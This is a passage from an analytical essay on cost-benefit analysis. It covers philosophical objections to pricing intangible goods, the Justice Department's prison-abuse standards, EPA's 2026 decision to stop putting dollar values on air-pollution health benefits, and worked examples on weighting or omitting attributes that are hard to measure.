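The third step is the weak point, because the official may simply be unsure. Someone holding a box in each hand may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a coin to one, yet each box has a definite weight. The experiments on weights show that people's judgements are often this imprecise. But scales would settle the question about the boxes, and it is hard to say what would settle the question about the prisoners. The argument makes it plausible that people's rankings have gaps, but doesn't prove it.

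### When a price misunderstands what it measures

Elizabeth Anderson's objection, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), would apply even if people could rank everything. She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use commodities, but they respect people and love their friends. A price is appropriate for things people may use and trade. Someone who names a sum that would make up for losing a friend has misunderstood friendship.

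In *Pricing the Priceless*, Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that the fatal flaw of cost-benefit analysis is its attempt to reduce a policy's effects to dollars. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* similarly objects to the prison analysis, arguing that rape is a crime and that treating it as a market exchange leaves out the coercion that defines it. It also calls separately pricing 17 categories of abuse distasteful, and pointless because the rule would have been the same without those prices.

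The Department took its figures from a survey of the public about taxes and from jury awards after assaults. The article misdescribes this part of the method by saying that the Department asked how much victims would pay to avoid rape and how much they would accept in exchange for being raped. A jury that awards damages is not setting a price at which anyone may commit the crime. But the Department invited this reading by calling its second method "willingness to accept".

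### Replies to the objections

Sunstein replies that a trade-off describes a choice and does not imply that the things traded are alike. A government will spend a limited amount on preventing prison rape, whatever standards it adopts. Parents likewise spend limited sums on their children's safety without thinking that children are like money. Stating the amount lets other people challenge it and compare it with spending elsewhere.

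This answers the charge that pricing erases the differences between goods well, but it answers Anderson only partly, because the way an official arrives at a price can itself be disrespectful. Sunstein accepts that some calculations are out of place, such as putting a money value on a last holiday with a dying spouse. A government has more reason to calculate, since it must justify its spending to many people, but it can choose which calculation to publish.

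The Department could have avoided most of the offence by dividing the cost by various possible values of N, instead of setting v and solving for N. The standards would cost $360 million a year in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, for 209,400 victims.

| If abuse fell by | People spared each year | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 209 | $1,720,000 |
| 1% | 2,094 | $172,000 |
| 5% | 10,470 | $34,400 |

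An official can decide whether $34,400 is too much to spend on sparing someone from abuse without asking what sum would compensate a victim. Anderson's objection is therefore strong against the compensation figures but much weaker against break-even analysis in this form. The critics are also right that these standards didn't need the detailed prices, since few people would refuse to pay $34,400. The decision would have been harder for the commission's stricter standards, which would cost about $570,000 per person spared if they cut abuse by 5 percent.

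A forced choice does not show that the person had a ranking, although another reply is that it reveals one. The Attorney General did have to issue some standards, and any choice implies a limit on what the government will pay. But the official with two programmes might free the ten prisoners rather than spare 101 from abuse, and on another day spare 100 rather than free the ten. Since sparing 101 is better than sparing 100, these choices form a cycle, and no set of numbers can represent them.

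Sunstein borrows a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew between choosing for a reason and picking without one. An agency that picks would usually break US law, which forbids arbitrary decisions. An agency therefore has good reason to settle on a trade-off and apply it consistently, even if it did not exist before.

A model can also leave some options unranked. The Department's two methods give an average value per victim of about $183,000 or $248,000. Suppose an analyst accepts every value in that range and ranks one option above another only if it is better at all of them. The standards for community facilities cost $12.8 million a year. If they spare 80 people a year, they are worth at least $14.6 million and rank above saving the money. If they spare 40, they are worth at most $9.9 million and rank below saving the money on the priced benefits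 alone. If they spare 60, they are worth between $11 million and $14.9 million, so the model does not rank the two options.

Sparing 61 people would be better than sparing 60, but the model still would not rank sparing 61 against saving the money. This matches the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and here it involves no contradiction. The argument therefore rules out giving every option a single number, but it does not rule out a model with ranges. Such a model gives no answer for cases that fall within the range, so officials have to decide those on other grounds. It also does not answer Anderson's objection, because it still uses prices.

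## Leaving out benefits that are hard to value: US air pollution rules

The Department of Justice did not put a money value on dignity, but its prison standards looked worthwhile even without one. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, after doing so for decades. Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can cause early death from heart and lung disease. Ozone near the ground inflames the airways.

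EPA used to price these benefits in three steps. Analysts estimated how much a rule would reduce pollution, used health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and multiplied each by a dollar value. For smaller rules, they often multiplied the tons of pollution prevented by an average benefit per ton instead.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by the economists Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick, points out that most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades have come from preventing deaths from these two pollutants. When EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and produce up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

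### What EPA changed

The new policy first appeared with a rule on gas turbines, which EPA finalised on January 9, 2026. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that help form fine particles and ozone. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), EPA says its past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", and will report only tons of emissions until it has enough confidence in the modelling.

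EPA mainly objects to using an average benefit per ton, because a ton of nitrogen oxides does more harm upwind of a city than in a sparsely populated area, and how it reacts depends on the weather and the other gases in the air. EPA also doubts that it can measure the benefit of cleaning air that already meets the national standards.

The turbine analysis still describes the health effects, including early death, in words but puts no number on them. The same language would go into all new clean-air rules, according to an internal email reported in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

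### What a ton of pollution would have to cost

The turbine rule tightened the limits for some new turbines and loosened them for large, efficient ones that run less than 45 percent of the time. EPA expects the looser limit to save owners $53 million to $106 million, because efficient turbines burn less gas. Subtracting the cost of the tighter limits leaves expected savings of $34 million to $87 million for the whole rule.

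EPA had proposed a much stricter rule in 2024. According to a petition from Clean Air Task Force, Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club (2026), the agency valued the proposal's health benefits at $107 million to $505 million. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* gives the upper figure as $670 million. The final rule drops nearly all of the proposed emission reductions, and in its first years it may raise emissions above what the 2006 standards allowed.

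EPA counted the fuel savings from the looser limit over each turbine's 30-year life, but listed the extra emissions only up to 2032. The turbines built in any one year would add 47 to 94 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they do so for 30 years, and future tons are discounted at 3 percent like the savings, the looser limit saves about $11,000 for each extra ton. It is therefore worth having only if a ton does less than about $11,000 of harm, and EPA's analysis left out a dollar value for that harm.

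The 2024 estimate suggests that a ton does more than $11,000 of harm. Dividing $107 million to $505 million by the tons the proposal would have prevented through 2032, discounted at the estimate's own rate of 2 percent, gives about $14,000 to $65,000 a ton. This calculation is rough, and the low end is close enough to $11,000 that the looser limit could still save more than it costs for a turbine far from any town. But it gives a reason to think that the looser limit costs the public more than it saves, and nothing in the 2026 analysis indicates this.

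### A repeal that survives the missing benefits, and larger ones that may not

In February 2026, EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal-fired power plants. The repeal saves the industry $670 million over ten years. EPA expects it to increase mercury emissions by up to about 1,500 pounds a year, along with up to 7 tons of metals such as arsenic and lead. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) lists these increases without giving them a dollar value, then reports the cost savings as the repeal's net benefits.

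Counting the benefits that EPA used to value in dollars would probably not have changed the result here. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that in 2024 the agency expected the limits to bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, at a cost of $860 million. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, EPA's proposal for the repeal had put the lost benefits at $340 million, which is about half of the savings.

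But neither estimate covers all the pollutants. If the $340 million can be compared directly with the $670 million in savings, the repeal is worthwhile only if the harms that the $340 million leaves out, such as mercury damage to babies' brains, come to less than $330 million over ten years. EPA could have asked its scientists whether those harms were below that amount, even if none of them could give an exact figure.

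The sums are far larger for greenhouse gas rules, which also reduce fine particles because less fuel is burned. Jones (2026), in *EPA Emissions Repeal*, reports that EPA claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion from ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February and about $310 billion from repealing key limits on power plants in a rule it signed on September 14. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing the standards for cars and power plants will do about $780 billion of damage, in addition to the climate damage.

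That is about half of the savings EPA claims from the two repeals, although the figures do not cover exactly the same vehicles. The health damage alone would therefore not outweigh the combined savings, but the health and climate damage together might. For power plants alone, Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards* concluded, based on the 2025 proposal, that the health damage outweighed the savings.

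### What the law and federal guidance require

No court appears to have ruled on the new policy by early December 2026. Two challenges to the mercury repeal are before the federal appeals court in Washington. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* that the parties had yet to file significant arguments on the merits. The same court refused in June to strike down the 2024 standard for fine particles (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*), but that ruling did not settle how EPA must value benefits. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling.

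The challengers may find it hard to show that the law requires EPA to put a dollar value on benefits. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider cost before regulating mercury from power plants, but it did not say how to weigh costs against benefits. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, says the agency must consider both but that no particular method is legally enforceable, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

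The four groups reply that an agency must give good reasons for abandoning a long-standing practice. They cite a 2008 ruling against another agency, which had left greenhouse gases out of its calculations because estimates of their harm varied. The court said the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". The groups also cite a Clean Air Act section on periodic reports to Congress that forbids EPA to assume by default that a benefit is worth nothing. They acknowledge that this section does not directly apply to the turbine rule.

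The clearest instructions come from the executive branch. Executive Order 12866, in force since 1993, tells agencies to count effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". The White House budget office explains how in its guidance, Circular A-4, first issued in 2003. Under the circular, agencies should use sound numbers rather than descriptions where feasible, and give the full range of likely results where the numbers are uncertain. They should also count a rule's side effects, good and bad. For important effects that nobody can quantify, the circular recommends break-even analysis and a table that lists the effects and highlights the most important.

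The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it early in 2025 and brought back the 2003 text. This reversal does not explain EPA's policy, because the reinstated text calls for the numbers that EPA stopped providing. EPA states in its turbine analysis that it followed the circular. The analysis describes the health effects in words but gives no range for their value and no break-even figure.

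### How a small weight reverses a choice

Leaving an attribute out of an additive model gives it a weight of zero, which ranks the options as if they all did equally well on it. Someone who omits an attribute because its value is uncertain is therefore still valuing it at zero, which usually nobody believes is correct.

In the invented hospital example, plan A scored 0.56 and plan B 0.50 on recovery time and free beds. Suppose the managers left out patients' privacy because they had no unit for it. Plan A sends people home sooner by treating them on crowded open wards, and would score 0.2 for privacy. Plan B has more single rooms and would score 0.8. If privacy has a weight of w, and the other two attributes share the rest in the same proportions as before, plan B wins when

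0.50(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.56(1 − w) + 0.2w.

This simplifies to 0.66w > 0.06, so B wins at any weight above about 9 percent.

| Weight of privacy | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 9.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The managers had rated the swings in recovery and beds at 100 and 60, so a weight of 9.1 percent for privacy corresponds to a rating of 16. Since the 100 points for recovery cover ten days, 16 points are worth 1.6 days. The managers should therefore prefer plan B if they would accept a recovery two days longer in exchange for moving from the worst level of privacy to the best.

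A rough range is enough to answer that. If some managers would give privacy a weight of 15 percent and others 40 percent, plan B wins at every weight in that range. A range of 5 to 20 percent would not settle the choice, but the managers would know which disagreement to work on.

Critics can also challenge an explicit guess, as they could the Department of Energy's price for a worker's death. The model contains no figure for privacy that a critic of plan A could challenge.

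### Measuring something without pinning it down

In *How to Measure Anything* (2007), the consultant Douglas Hubbard defines a measurement as an observation that reduces uncertainty, with the result expressed as a number. By this definition, a survey that narrows a range from "between 1 and 50" to "between 10 and 20" is a measurement, even though the answer is still imprecise. Many people call an outcome unmeasurable when they mean that nobody can measure it exactly, and Hubbard argues that this standard is too strict.

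One of his examples is the rule of five. If you pick five people at random from a large group and ask each for a number, the median for the whole group has a 94 percent chance of lying between their lowest and highest answers. It falls outside that range only if all five answers are above it or all five are below it. Each of these has a probability of (1/2)⁵, so the chance of missing the median is 2/32, or about 6 percent.

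The hospital could ask five patients how many extra days of recovery they would accept to go from the worst privacy to the best. Suppose they answer 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 days. The answers vary widely, but all of them are above 1.6 days, the point at which plan B becomes better than plan A. Five short interviews would give the managers good evidence that the typical patient prefers plan B.

The rule accounts only for random sampling error. It does not correct for a badly worded question, and the experiments on weights found that wording can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. It also does not show whether the typical patient's trade-off is the right one to use. Hubbard's argument is strongest for uncertain facts, such as how many people a pollutant kills, and weaker for trade-offs that people may work out only when asked.

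EPA has tried something similar for fine particles. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences urged the agency to describe uncertainty better. EPA then asked experts to judge how much exposure raises the risk of death and how sure they were. For years, it used their answers in its analyses of major rules.

### False precision

EPA's stated reason for the change is a fair criticism of reporting only a single figure. If a benefit could be anywhere from $100 million to $500 million, a headline figure of $300 million misleads people. Reporting the range would fix this, and EPA comes close to accepting that when it complains that earlier analyses gave point estimates "instead of just ranges".

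Resources for the Future answers that EPA had published ranges for decades, along with tests of how the results changed under different assumptions. In the 2024 turbine proposal, the agency used three sets of values per ton because it did not know where the turbines would be installed. This imperfectly addresses the complaint about averages.

EPA also tolerates more uncertainty about costs than about health effects. Its estimate of the savings from the looser turbine limit depends on how many efficient turbines companies will build. The agency calls this number uncertain, assumes two to four every five years, and publishes the resulting range in dollars. It could have published a dollar range for health effects too. The four groups cite a study from 2000 that found agencies had overestimated the costs of half the rules it examined and underestimated the costs of only three.

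The doubt about benefits in air that already meets the national standards is more serious, since it could bring the low end of the range close to zero. Resources for the Future replies that the standards are a policy choice and do not mark a level below which particles are harmless. EPA wrote in 2024 that studies continued to show harm rising steadily with exposure, with no safe threshold, though it was less sure about the lowest concentrations. Showing the disputed benefits separately suits this case well. EPA has in the past reported how much of the benefit came from air above the standard and how much from air below it, so readers who doubted the benefits below the standard could ignore them.

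### Double counting and side benefits

Avoiding double counting justifies leaving out only the part of a benefit that the model already counts. If patients in single rooms sleep better and go home sooner, the score for days of recovery already includes some of the value of privacy. The managers should then score privacy only for its own sake. With pollution, analysts could credit two rules with the same cleaner air. They avoid this by comparing each rule with a baseline that includes the other rules already in force.

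Business groups make a related complaint that reductions in fine particles count too much in rules about other pollutants. For example, a limit on mercury may pass a cost-benefit test mainly because the equipment that traps mercury also traps particles. According to Bracewell, Holmstead told The New York Times that EPA's change could address this complaint.

The complaint has some force as a legal argument, since Congress may have meant EPA to judge a mercury rule by its effect on mercury, but it is a weak argument about which option is better for people. The speed limit of 55 miles per hour that Congress set in 1974 to save fuel also saved lives on the road, and those lives were worth as much as if Congress had been aiming to save them. If a cheaper rule aimed directly at particles would save as many lives as the mercury rule, analysts should add it to the list of options. Listing the side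 benefits on their own line would let a court or a minister exclude them if the law requires it.

### Room for manipulation

When something is hard to measure, officials can choose a number that supports the answer they want. This would be harder with days of recovery than with a score for privacy. But officials can also choose which attributes to leave out, and readers are less likely to notice an omission than a suspicious number.

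EPA's treatment of side benefits has changed with the party in power. In 2020 the agency gave them little weight and concluded that limits on toxic metals from power plants were not justified. In 2023 and 2024 it counted them and reached the opposite conclusion, and in 2026 it reversed itself again. Critics of either party can reasonably suspect that the agency chose its method to support the policy it wanted.

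Fixing the method before the options are known protects against this. The Brisbane executives, for example, fixed their weights before anyone scored a project. EPA had such a method in its economic guidelines, which it revised in 2024 after outside review. The four groups object that the turbine rule departs from these guidelines without mentioning them.

### Tribe's warning about numbers that crowd out the rest

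The law professor Laurence Tribe gave a deeper reason for caution in his article "Trial by Mathematics" (1971). Suppose that a palm print on a knife used in a murder resembles the defendant's, and an expert testifies that only one person in a thousand has such a print. The jury must also consider whether someone planted the knife to frame the defendant, but no expert can give a figure for that. Tribe feared that the one available figure would lead jurors to give too little weight to considerations that had none, however important they were.

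Later experiments with mock jurors give his fear mixed support, since jurors often gave statistics less weight than probability theory recommends. The fear is more plausible for government reports, which many people know only from a headline. The first paragraph of EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a public summary of the mercury repeal, states that Americans will save $670 million and does not mention any increase in mercury.

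Tribe's warning counts at least as much against pricing only some effects as against putting numbers on intangibles, which is how it is often used. He wanted to keep such figures away from juries, but a regulator can't avoid them because a rule's costs are already in dollars. Describing the benefits only in words then creates the imbalance that Tribe described.

The warning supports two precautions. A score of 0.8 for privacy may lead managers to think they have dealt with the subject, so the analyst should note in writing what the score leaves out, such as the distress of a patient who overhears a neighbour's diagnosis. If an attribute's range is so wide that any total including it would mislead, the analyst can show it separately, beside the total. Showing an attribute separately also suits people who think it cannot be measured on the same scale as money at all.

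As with the proposed table of drug harms, managers who are given a note or a separate display must still decide whether plan B's better privacy makes up for its lower score. Adding the break-even weight of 9 percent, or the 1.6 days, gives them a specific figure to judge.

### When an attribute may be left out

Leaving out an attribute is harmless if the options hardly differ on it. More generally, suppose the leading option is ahead by g on the measured attributes, and the runner-up could be ahead by at most d on the omitted one. If that attribute deserves a weight of at most w, including it cannot change the winner as long as

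w × d < (1 − w) × g.

For plans A and B, g is 0.06. If nobody would give privacy a weight above 30 percent, the managers could ignore it as long as plan B's lead on privacy was less than 0.14, but that lead is actually 0.6.

An analyst can also omit an attribute that favours the option already in the lead, since including it would only widen the gap. This is why the Department of Justice could leave dignity without a dollar value. EPA's omission is riskier because the cost savings favour looser limits and repeals, while the omitted health benefits count against them. An agency that left the same benefits out of the case for a stricter rule would understate that case, but the omission would do no harm if the rule passed anyway.

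Sometimes an attribute matters but is not worth measuring. Suppose the managers settle on a weight of 20 percent for privacy. They think there is an 80 percent chance that plan B scores 0.6 higher on it, and a 20 percent chance that the plans are equal. Plan B is better overall by 0.072 in the first case, and plan A is better by 0.048 in the second. If they choose plan B now, their expected loss from being wrong is 0.2 × 0.048, or about 0.01. A day of recovery is worth 0.05 with these weights, so even a perfect study of privacy would be worth only about a fifth of a day. If the study would delay every patient's treatment by a week, they should use their rough estimate instead.

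This saves them the study but does not justify a weight of zero, which would have led them to choose plan A. EPA has less excuse to cite the effort involved, because it already had the software, the health studies and, for the turbine proposal, the finished estimates.
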